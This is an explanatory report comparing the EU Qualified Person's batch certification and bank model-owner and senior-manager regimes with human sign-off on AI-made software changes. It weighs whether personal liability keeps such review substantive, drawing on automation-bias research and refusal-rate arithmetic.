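# Named personal accountability for releases: the EU Qualified Person, bank model owners and the review of AI-made changes

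## What it means for one person to answer for a release

In a few regulated industries, a product cannot go into use until one named person has answered for it. In the EU, a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch of medicine before its release. Banks name individuals who answer for their quantitative models, and UK regulators can punish senior managers personally for failures in the areas they run. Most software is released without such rules. A programmer proposes a change (a "pull request"), a colleague reads and approves it, and it goes live.

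An AI-made change is a change to software, a model or a process whose content comes mainly from an AI system. Such changes are now common, and some projects require a person to sign for them. *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of rules for contributors to the Linux operating system's kernel, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the origin of the code. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-written code, add their own line and take full responsibility for it.

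Signing a release adds something only if it changes what the signer does beforehand or what can happen to the signer afterwards, since the code is the same either way. There is reason to doubt that it changes what the signer does. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-made changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. About 47% worked in organisations that rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools paid for the survey, so its figures call for some caution.

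### Why name an individual

When a complex system fails, many people have usually contributed, and each can blame another. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *The Problem of Many Hands*, an online introduction, traces the phrase in its references to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Blame can be hard to assign even when nobody is evading it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame someone who had no control over the events, and that computers obscure the link between a person's act and its eventual consequences. When forty people share responsibility, each person's share can be too small to act on.

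An AI author is one more contributor to a release, and nobody can punish it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper from the same survey, respondents said their effort depended on, among other things, the change having an identifiable owner after it went in. That paper also cites a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 74% of those policies require human involvement.

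When one person is named for a release, that person has the authority to refuse it beforehand. If the release fails, investigators know whom to ask, and the named person has something to lose. The programmer Mark Seemann illustrates the last point with a courtroom scene in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026). The defendant protests that the language model wrote the bug, and the judge replies that he cannot send a model to prison but can sentence whoever signed off on the release.

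Naming a person on a form does not give that person control over what is released. The newsletter article *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this danger, the "moral crumple zone", which describes a human placed to absorb the blame for a machine they never really controlled. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, observes that people left nominally responsible for an automated process can describe what the system did but cannot answer for it. Naming an individual makes blame easy to assign, but it may not make releases safer.

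### Certifier, owner, executive

A named accountable person is an identified individual, rather than a team or company, who must answer for a release or a system. The term covers three quite different jobs.

The Qualified Person (QP) answers for one batch at a time and must certify it before release. A bank's model owner is accountable for a model's development, use and performance for as long as it runs. A senior manager under UK financial regulation holds a designated top post and answers for an entire area of the business.

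Suppose an AI system rewrites part of a bank's credit-scoring model, and the new version turns away applicants it should accept. A certifier would have to explain why they passed it. The model owner would have to explain what the bank was using the model for and why nobody noticed the refusals in the following months. The senior manager, who may never have heard of the change, would have to explain whether the area had competent reviewers and sensible limits on what could go live.

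A certifier is someone whose signature is required for a release, whereas an owner or an executive may answer for a release without signing anything. This difference matters for proposals to copy these regimes for AI-made changes, because a certifier is liable for how each item is read, while an executive is liable for how the process is designed. An executive might meet that duty with a well-documented procedure even if nobody reads much of what is released.

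### What the named person stands to lose

Accountability may mean only that a person must explain themselves to their employer and could, at worst, be dismissed. Seemann expects this where the damage stays inside the organisation. Personal liability is narrower and means that the individual can personally be fined, prosecuted or sued, or can lose their licence.

Professional and regulatory discipline is the form of accountability closest to that of the QP and the senior manager. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's code on medicines, requires member states to enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. The QPs' European association drafted such a code because it knew of none from any authority, according to *New Code of Conduct for QPs developed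 by EQPA*. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority describes its regime as making finance professionals individually accountable to their employers and to the regulators, so both forms of accountability can apply at once. The law firm Doyle Clayton notes that the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a reasonable person in that post would have taken. The penalty can be a heavy fine or a ban. Another law firm, Linklaters, reports that the UK's bank supervisor fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed IT migration of 2018, for which the bank itself paid £48.5 million.

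Civil liability means compensating whoever was harmed, and it often falls on the company. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a false refund policy, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812 Canadian dollars and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employer can also pay a judgment against an employee.

A company cannot serve a prison sentence for an employee, so criminal liability is the hardest kind to pass on. It does not always fall on the party with the most control. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She had been watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that crash investigators also faulted Uber because its system did too little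 to keep the driver's attention on the road.

### Substantive and nominal review

Review is substantive when its outcome depends on the content of the change, meaning that the reviewer can find faults, looks for them, and can stop the release. It is nominal if the reviewer would sign regardless of the content. European data protection law already makes a similar distinction. A company cannot escape the rules on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", according to EU guidelines quoted by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a "token gesture" does not count.

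Four conditions decide whether a reviewer is in a position to do substantive work.

- **Information.** The reviewer needs to see what the change does and why. The Dutch data protection authority, in AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests that a decision may still count as fully automated if the human has no room to weigh anything beyond the algorithm's own data. With AI-made code, part of the information may never have existed. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that no human author formed an intent, so the reviewer has nobody to ask and must reconstruct the purpose from the code.
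- **Competence.** The reviewer must be able to judge what he or she sees. Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence, the EDPS reports, and some followed its scores uncritically.
- **Time.** Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three categories. Excessive workloads were one reason why, in the EDPS's account, they could not supervise it in any meaningful way.
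- **Power to refuse.** Some of those advisers' managers discouraged overrides or banned them outright. The law firm DLA Piper lists independence as a separate requirement, but a reviewer who fears the consequences of saying no lacks the power in practice. The loss seems to change how people see their own role as well: in the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

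These conditions make substantive review possible but do not guarantee it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a somewhat different set of four: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions". They argue that the first three are enough to make a person morally responsible, but that effective oversight also requires the fourth, because someone who could avert a risk must also want to. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, illustrates the gap between ability and intention. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override its debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

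Personal liability mainly gives the reviewer a reason to examine the code. It does not by itself provide an explanation of the code, time to review it or a manager who will accept a delay, although a reviewer facing a fine may demand all of these before signing.

### Telling the two apart

A signature looks the same after either kind of review, so an outsider needs another measure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often operators override the system, and planting anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly they respond.

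The most direct test is the share of planted faults a reviewer finds. Skitka used it in *Automation*, a report for NASA, on 80 students in a simplified flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events but failed to announce six. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. But the test covers only the faults somebody thought to plant, and an AI system may make others. Reviewers who know that a test is running may also read more carefully than usual. A reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so the tester also has to count the sound changes the reviewer rejects.

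The refusal rate is cheaper, since most organisations already have the records, but it is easy to misread. Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty changes the reviewer stops, and *a* the share of sound changes he or she stops by mistake. Then

refusal rate = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

A reviewer's refusal rate alone does not show how well they catch faults. Suppose 1% of 10,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer who rejects 90 of the 100 faulty changes and no sound ones has a refusal rate of 0.9%. A reviewer who rejects 90 changes at random has the same rate but will catch about one fault. The newsletter article on AI accountability proposes that a human who overrules a model 0.1% of the time is not overseeing anything, but that follows only if the model is wrong much more often than once in a thousand cases. A high refusal rate is also weak evidence of good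 review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of reviewers said they would block an AI-authored change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These figures measure the reviewers' caution, not whether the blocked changes were bad.

Time per item is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. Nobody reads 400 lines of code in twenty seconds, so someone who signs that quickly has reviewed the code in name only. Longer times are less reliable evidence, because an expert may read quickly and a reviewer may leave the window open over lunch. Averages also mix trivial items with hard ones.

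### Automation bias

Reviewing a machine's work carries a particular risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Missing an event because the aid failed to announce it is an error of omission, and following a wrong prompt is an error of commission. Skitka's students with the aid followed wrong prompts in an average of 3.92 of six cases, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always accurate. They still did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Automation can thus reduce total errors while making the human a poor check on those that remain.

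The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and military cadets did so in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to discount correct advice. But the experiment could not measure omissions, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and these are the more likely error for someone signing an AI-made change that has passed every automated test.

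Some poor reviews have little to do with deference to machines. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Fear of a penalty might make reviewers more attentive without helping those who lack the skill to judge the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which leaves open how much accountability can achieve.

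Would naming a person and holding them liable for a release keep human review of AI-made changes substantive? Legal texts set out what existing regimes require of the named person. Economic and legal theory predicts how liability should change that person's behaviour, and controlled experiments test the prediction on a small scale. Evidence on what happens when the stakes are real comes from case records, current practice with AI-made work, and natural experiments in which a law made names or signatures compulsory.

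## What EU law requires of the Qualified Person

A Qualified Person (QP) certifies a batch of medicine much as a programmer approves a colleague's change. Other people made the item, and it goes out once the reviewer signs, but the law regulates the QP's signature far more closely. A 2001 directive of the European Parliament and Council creates the role and obliges every member state to enforce it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), sets out the working detail and has applied since April 2016. It allows other people to do nearly all of the checking, although the directive read alone might suggest that the QP checks every batch.

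### The duty to have a QP

A medicine sold in the EU depends on two licences. The marketing authorisation covers the product and fixes how the company must make and test it. The manufacturing authorisation covers the factory or importer, and a company must have at least one QP to get it. The national authority sends its agents to verify the application before it grants the manufacturing authorisation.

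Under Article 48 of the directive, the manufacturer must have a QP "permanently and continuously at his disposal", so a factory whose only QP leaves has nobody who can lawfully certify its batches. If a new QP takes over unexpectedly, the manufacturer must inform the authority immediately. An owner who holds the right qualifications may act as their own QP, which suggests that the drafters cared more about competence than about independence from the business.

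The manufacturer must also enable the QP to work, "for example by placing at his disposal all the necessary facilities". The directive does little else to protect the QP's time or independence. Articles 48 to 52 don't limit how many batches one person may certify in a day or protect the QP against dismissal. Article 51 imposes the QP's duties "without prejudice to his relationship with" the manufacturer, so the QP answers to the state for each batch while working for the company that wants to sell it. The duty to report a sudden replacement is some safeguard, since the authority will learn when a company removes a QP it finds difficult.

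### Who may be a QP

Article 49 requires the Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. A course of three and a half years is enough if a year of practical training and a university-level examination follow it. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including experimental physics, organic chemistry, toxicology and the study of medicinal plants and animals. The Qualified Person also needs two years' experience of analysing and testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. A five-year degree cuts this to one year and a six-year degree to six months.

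States have some latitude in deciding who qualifies as a QP. *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP*, a trade news item, reports that the Danish authority can waive the requirement that candidates have studied every subject on the list. The item suggests that other states could do the same to avert a shortage of QPs.

The subjects listed in Article 49 include neither statistics nor computing, so a person can meet every condition in the article without having learned how to judge a predictive model or a piece of software. Annex 16 fills part of the gap by requiring QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility. They should also be able to prove continuous training in the type of product, the production processes, technical advances and changes to GMP. If a factory adopts a new kind of software, how well these provisions work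 depends on the training, and the annex does not prescribe its content or length.

### Certification and the register

For a medicine made in the EU, the QP is responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. For a batch from outside the EU, the QP must ensure that a laboratory in a member state has identified what the product contains, measured at least all the active substances and run any other test that the marketing authorisation requires. The QP can be relieved of this duty only where the EU has suitable arrangements with the exporting country.

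The QP then certifies in a register that the batch meets these conditions. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. One stated purpose of the whole procedure is to let investigators readily identify the QPs involved and find the relevant records if a defect is discovered or the company has to recall a batch.

Annex 16 divides a release into three parts: staff check the manufacture and testing of the batch, the QP certifies it, and the company moves it into saleable stock. Until the QP certifies it, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The manufacturer should have safeguards against shipping it early, such as separate storage, labels or a validated computer system. If a company records certification electronically, Annex 11, the existing GMP annex on computerised systems, requires the system to let only QPs certify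 a batch and to record who did so.

A QP who does nothing therefore stops the batch. The Polish job-centre advisers mentioned earlier had the opposite default, because the algorithm's category stood unless someone overrode it. Blocking release by default does not make anyone read more carefully, but a QP who runs out of time will delay the medicine instead of releasing it unreviewed, provided they are willing to withhold the signature.

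### Three duties in person, twenty-one through others

Paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16 lists what the QP must ensure personally before certifying a batch:

- the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification;
- the company has complied with any additional requirements of national law;
- the certification is on record in the register.

Unless national law requires more, a QP can perform all three without looking at the medicine, the test results or the batch's manufacturing record.

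Paragraph 1.7 adds twenty-one points that the QP is responsible for securing but may delegate to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties". These include almost everything an outsider would imagine a QP doing. The QP or a delegate must establish that manufacture followed GMP and the marketing authorisation, that the records are complete, and that the test results meet the specification. They must also check that the starting materials comply with the marketing authorisation, that auditors have visited the relevant sites, and that no open complaint or recall prevents certification of the batch.

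The annex states that the QP will have to rely on the company's quality system, but should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Much of the job is therefore judging whether the people and procedures behind the batch file are reliable.

Delegation on this scale is hard to avoid, because one medicine may pass through several factories and depend on many suppliers, and nobody could inspect all of that for every batch. But it also makes nominal review possible. A QP could perform the three personal duties, glance at a colleague's completed checklist and sign. A QP who knew nothing about what lay behind the checklist would breach the requirement of detailed knowledge, but Annex 16 does not set a minimum amount to read. The QP must decide, and an inspector may later disagree.

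### One batch after a process change

If a tablet manufacturer dries its granules for thirty minutes instead of forty, the slightly damper granules could produce tablets that pass every test this month but break down sooner on the pharmacy shelf.

The engineers who want the change write an assessment of its effects. If the marketing authorisation specifies the drying time, the company also needs approval for a variation (an amendment to that licence). Production staff run trial batches at the new setting, and the laboratory begins storing tablets to retest over the following months and years. Before the QP certifies the first commercial batch made after the change, point 1.7.15 requires that somebody has evaluated the impact of any change to manufacturing or testing and completed any additional checks and tests.

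The table follows that batch to its certificate. The division of labour is illustrative and will differ between companies.

| Stage | Who does the work | What the QP has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the shorter drying time | Engineers and quality staff | A written evaluation, or a delegate's word that one exists (1.7.15) |
| Showing that the new setting works | Production staff | A report on the trial batches, or a statement that the process remains validated (1.7.12) |
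| Supplying the active substance | An outside company | An audit report, perhaps by a contractor (1.7.3 and section 2) |
| Making the batch | Machine operators | Records that the appropriate staff have endorsed (1.7.11) |
| Testing the tablets | The laboratory | Results to set against the specification (1.7.13) |
| Packing at another site | That site's staff and QP | The other QP's signed confirmation (Appendix I) |
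| Certifying the batch | The QP | First-hand knowledge of the authorisation and the register entry (1.6) |

Only the item in the last row has to be first-hand. A conscientious QP will read the documents listed in the other rows, but still trusts that the operators recorded what they did and that the laboratory tested the right samples.

The laboratory results are the best evidence in the file because they come from the batch itself, but they show only what the laboratory tested for. In the valsartan contamination, a changed process had introduced an impurity that the routine tests did not cover. In the drying example, the most informative results would come from tablets stored for two years, long after the first batch has gone out, so the Qualified Person must certify that batch partly on a forecast. Point 1.7.14 requires ongoing stability data to keep supporting certification, so bad results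 should halt later batches.

The quality of that forecast depends on the engineers' assessment, and a delegate may be the only person who checks it on the QP's behalf. If nobody assessed the change, the QP has plainly failed. The annex is less clear about a careful assessment that turns out to be wrong. A QP who read it and missed the error might be blameless, and so might one who relied on a competent colleague. But the second QP has added nothing to the safety of the change, and a rule that treats the two alike gives a busy QP little reason to read the assessment.

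A software reviewer who approves a change because the automated tests pass relies on others in a similar way. The QP has an advantage, because the factory should have a record of the evaluation and the people who wrote it are usually still there to ask. Practitioners reviewing AI-made code complained that they had nobody to ask about the purpose of a change. A team that wanted to borrow from the QP regime could start by requiring a person to write and defend an evaluation before anyone signs.

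### When reliance is well founded

Annex 16's rules on audits and imports suggest what would count as the "on-going assurance" that the QP needs, though the annex does not define the term.

A QP often relies on third-party audits, particularly of factories that make active substances. The audit report should describe in detail what the auditors examined, and someone has to determine whether manufacture complies with GMP. The QP should ensure that the report receives a written final assessment and approval, and should have access to its supporting documents. If an outsourced activity has a critical effect on quality, the QP should know the audit's outcome before certifying the affected batches. Auditors should repeat their audits at intervals that reflect the risk.

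The import rules are stricter. A manufacturer may want to take its samples at the foreign factory before shipping, rather than after the batch arrives. The risk is that the samples travel in better conditions than the batch, or that someone picks them to make the batch look good. The annex allows the practice if the company has audited the foreign site and compared samples taken there with samples taken after importation in a scientific study. The company must also keep analysing, periodically and at random, samples taken after arrival. It should notify the authority of any unexpected result, which may cast doubt on the samples taken abroad.

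Random re-testing would be the easiest element to apply to AI-made changes. A reviewer who relies on automated tests, or on one AI system to check another's code, could regularly pick a few approved changes at random and examine them in full. The results would help show whether relying on those checks was safe. An audit mainly shows what a factory's procedures were at the time of the visit. It is weaker evidence about a particular batch, and a certificate that rests on several audits can be several steps removed from anything the QP or a close colleague has seen.

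### Sharing the responsibility

Every manufacturing site in the EU must have at least one QP, so a batch that moves between sites can involve several. A QP at a site that does only part of the work signs a confirmation that the site followed GMP and its written agreement with the other manufacturer. Under the annex's definitions, that QP takes responsibility for the activities confirmed. The QP who certifies the finished batch may take full responsibility for all stages or share it with the confirming QPs.

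Sharing responsibility could easily recreate the problem of many hands, in which each contributor assumes that someone else has checked. Annex 16 counters this by requiring all parties to agree formally on a document that defines who is responsible for what. The document should also specify who assesses the effect of any deviation, since a gap there would be the most dangerous. In the drying example, the packing site's QP vouches for the blisters and cartons and need not consider the granules.

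The final QP must still ensure that all the necessary steps took place under accepted quality systems, however many sites took part, and should know of any deviation elsewhere that might affect compliance. When two software reviewers approve a change, it can easily be unclear which of them examined its security and which examined its logic.

### Batches that did not go to plan

Under Section 3 of Annex 16, a QP may consider certifying a batch despite an unexpected deviation from the marketing authorisation or from GMP, if several conditions are met. An example would be a power cut that stops the dryer five minutes early on one batch.

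This route is open only to batches whose product, packaging and ingredients all meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. It must also evaluate the potential effect on quality, safety or efficacy and conclude that it is negligible. It should consider adding the batch to its long-term stability programme. For biological medicines, such as vaccines, it must bear in mind that any departure from the approved process can have unexpected effects.

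The deviation must also be unexpected. A manufacturer that deliberately dries every batch for thirty minutes when its authorisation specifies forty has changed its process and cannot treat each batch as an unexpected deviation. To continue, it may have to apply for a variation.

Here the QP has considerable room for personal judgement because "negligible" has no numerical definition. The batch may be worth a lot of money, and the people who write the risk assessment may work for the managers who want the batch sold. A QP who knows the process can challenge the reasoning, but one who only confirms that a risk assessment is in the file in effect leaves the decision to its writers.

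### What the certificate states

Appendix II of Annex 16 lists the contents of a batch certificate: the product, the batch number, the destination countries, a statement, the QP's name and signature, and the date of signature. In the statement, the QP certifies in the first person that all manufacturing stages were "carried out in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU". For batches going to EU countries, the statement also covers compliance with the marketing authorisation.

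This is a broad declaration for one person to make about work at several sites. The form has no space for the tasks the QP delegated, the audits the QP relied on, or the deviations somebody judged negligible. An outsider cannot tell from the form whether the QP spent a day or a minute on the file, though an inspector who checks the supporting records may be able to.

The QP answers only for whether a batch conforms to what the regulator approved and to GMP, so a QP can correctly certify every batch of a medicine whose approved recipe is harmful. Ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime lies with the holder of the marketing authorisation, which is normally a company.

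That division depends on the marketing authorisation. Regulators have examined the product in advance, so the QP has a detailed standard to compare the batch against. A programmer reviewing an AI-made change seldom has such a standard, and must decide whether the change is a good idea as well as whether it matches its description. Requiring a QP-style signature for software without an equivalent of the marketing authorisation would leave the signatory with more to decide and less information to go on.

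### Personal liability is a national matter

The directive's articles on the QP leave enforcement and discipline to the member states and set no fines or prison terms. People harmed by a defective medicine can claim damages from the manufacturer, which the directive treats as a producer under EU product liability law. The ECA Foundation's *EQPA Code of Practice for QPs* (2024) has a separate annex on how individual countries implement the role.

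Germany's Medicines Act makes the QP responsible for each batch, in wording close to the directive's. The same act makes it a crime to put an unsafe medicine on the market. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine, reduced to up to one year or a fine if the offender was negligent. The offence is not specific to QPs. A prosecutor would have to show what the individual did wrong, and a QP who had reasonably relied on a colleague's work would have an obvious defence.

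France assigns the role to a *pharmacien responsable*, a pharmacist who must take part in the general management of the company. Besides batch release, the post covers matters such as advertising and the monitoring of side effects. French law makes the pharmacist personally responsible for compliance, although the company may also be liable. A *pharmacien responsable* who disagrees with management about a rule that protects public health must inform the national medicines agency. The pharmacists' professional order can ban its members from practising, temporarily or permanently.

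The UK kept the QP after it left the EU. Three professional bodies, for biologists, chemists and pharmacists, assess candidates and can discipline their own members. After hearing from both the QP and the company, the medicines regulator can forbid the company to use that person as a QP if it considers the person unqualified or failing in the job.

These arrangements give the QP different reasons to review carefully. The German penalty is severe, but a QP is probably unlikely to face it, since a prosecution would normally require a dangerous medicine and proof of individual fault. The British sanction is milder, but the regulator can impose it for poor work before any patient is harmed. The French model most strengthens the power to refuse a batch, because it makes the person one of the company's managers and legally requires them to take a dispute outside the company. None of the three gives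 the QP more time to read a batch file. The statutes don't show how often authorities punish QPs, or how much commercial pressure QPs feel when they consider rejecting a batch.

### The reform of 2026

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, gives the timetable in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The new directive, 2026/2649, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enters into force on 23 December. Most of its provisions will apply only from December 2028, so for now QPs continue to work under Articles 48 to 52 of the old directive.

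The February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the Qualified Person's role largely intact. Articles 151 to 154 replace the old articles and keep the duty to certify every batch in a register. The qualifications move to an annex, but according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade news report, this does not really make them easier to meet.

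The main addition concerns decentralised manufacture, in which a company carries out some steps at smaller sites under the control of a central one. The central site's QP must supervise the other sites, audit them regularly and visit them in person. The compromise text requires the resources for this work to match the number of sites and their activity. Articles 48 to 52 do not tie resources to workload in this way. A comparable rule for software would require a company that doubled its output of AI-made changes to show that its reviewers could keep up.

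### AI in the manufacturing rules

On 7 July 2025 the EU and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, published three drafts for comment (NSF, *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI*, 2025). One revises Annex 11, and another is a new annex on artificial intelligence, PIC/S's *Annex 22*. The draft Annex 22 covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, adequately qualified and trained staff should be responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable.

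Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. It must then describe the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how much testing the model has had.

Suppose a model flags cracked vials and an operator decides which ones to discard. Under the draft, the company could not assume that the operator catches what the model misses. It could check by putting vials with known cracks into the line, the planted-fault test described earlier. The test is a stronger safeguard than a signature because it produces evidence about the reviewer. The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well its people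 performed before.

Under other provisions, the system should record during testing which features of the data led to each classification, and someone should review whether those features are relevant before approving the test results. If the model, the surrounding system or the process changes, the company must evaluate whether to retest, document that evaluation, and fully justify any decision not to retest.

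The draft assigns a "process subject matter expert" to describe a model's intended use and acceptance criteria, and does not mention the QP. Under paragraph 1.7 of Annex 16, the QP would still be responsible for a batch inspected using such a model, and would normally rely on the expert's work.

The rules are not final. Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on language models and preferred a risk-based approach, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the restriction and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. In October 2026, *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), from the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, still described the text as a consultation draft. Until a final version takes effect, companies must apply the existing Annex 11, which is technology-neutral, as the software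 vendor Scilife points out.

If a language model had proposed the shorter drying time, the draft's restriction would apply only if that counted as a critical use. A company could argue that it does not, if engineers assess and test the idea as they would a colleague's. The QP would then receive the same kind of evaluation under point 1.7.15, and the certificate would have no field for the idea's source.

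## What bank rules require of model owners and senior managers

Like the QP, a bank's model owner is one identified individual who is accountable for something that others made. Neither the US nor the UK attaches a special legal liability to the role, and the owner does not usually face legal action if the model fails. The owner is accountable to managers inside the bank, who can withhold the owner's bonus or dismiss the owner. In the UK, the heaviest personal liability falls on senior managers, who may know nothing about the model.

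### The model owner in the 2011 US guidance

The best-known description of the role comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it by its reference numbers, SR 11-7 or OCC 2011-12. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank acts on a wrong estimate or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

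The guidance divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance. The model owner had "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. Owners had to ensure that the model was properly developed, validated and approved. They also had to identify new or changed models promptly and give validators all the information they needed.

Control staff measured the risk, set limits and managed the independent review, and they were supposed to have authority to restrict a model's use. To comply, a bank needed processes to confirm that owners and control staff were doing their jobs in line with policy. Internal auditors assessed whether the whole arrangement worked.

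The guidance gave model owners "ultimate accountability" but set no penalty for an owner who neglected the job. It was addressed to banks, so an examiner could criticise the bank, which could then discipline the owner.

US federal agencies can still use more general powers to fine or ban bank staff who take part in unsafe or unsound practices, whatever their job title. A ban requires proof of personal dishonesty or of a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Putting forward a mediocre model in good faith falls well short of that standard.

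### Why the owner is not the validator

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's covering letter, calls "effective challenge" a guiding principle. This means critical analysis by a second person who is objective, informed and able to identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives are the main reason to separate the validator from the owner. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that the people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Suppose the owner of a credit-scoring model earns a bonus based on the volume of new loans. The owner will want to know why if the model starts rejecting good applicants, but has less reason to question it if it starts accepting bad ones, because lending rises right away and the losses come later.

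The guidance said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. But developers could do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The guidance also suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations.

Competence meant technical skill and familiarity with the business that used the model. Influence meant explicit authority to challenge developers and to take findings to someone senior enough to act on them. Banks could show influence through a pattern of cases in which validation had led them to change a model or its use.

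That last test measures what reviewers achieve, whereas a signature shows only that they took part. Like the refusal rate, it can mislead, because a validator who needs a record of changes could demand trivial ones.

Effective challenge covers most of the conditions for substantive review, including the reviewer's competence and power to refuse. The guidance called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, which gives the reviewer the necessary information. It was vaguer about time, with only a call for banks to assign "appropriate resources" to validation.

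### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's new covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

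The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* no longer uses the term "model owner". It describes sound practice as identifying the person or people responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring. A bank could follow this by naming one person who built the model, another who validated it and a third who monitors it, without making anyone accountable for the whole model. That would bring back the problem of many hands, even though the bank had named each person.

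The new guidance keeps effective challenge, with a similar definition, but omits the link to validators' pay. It also drops the review of every model at least once a year and the advice to fully validate all models at set intervals. Banks may now vary the timing according to the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical constraints.

The agencies also changed the guidance so that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and it sets no enforceable standards. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that nobody validated a model can no longer object simply because the guidance recommends validation, and would have to show that the omission was unsafe, unsound or unlawful.

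There is a case for the change, because a uniform standard can push a bank into validating a minor marketing model as laboriously as the one that estimates its loan losses, and reviewers who must produce hundreds of reports may stop reading closely. The agencies said they revised the guidance to match the work to the risk. But a head of validation who wants more staff can no longer argue that examiners will criticise the bank for falling short of the guidance. The guidance also no longer gives banks a reason to keep their model owners, though many large banks probably will because they have built their policies around the role.

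### Generative AI falls outside the US guidance

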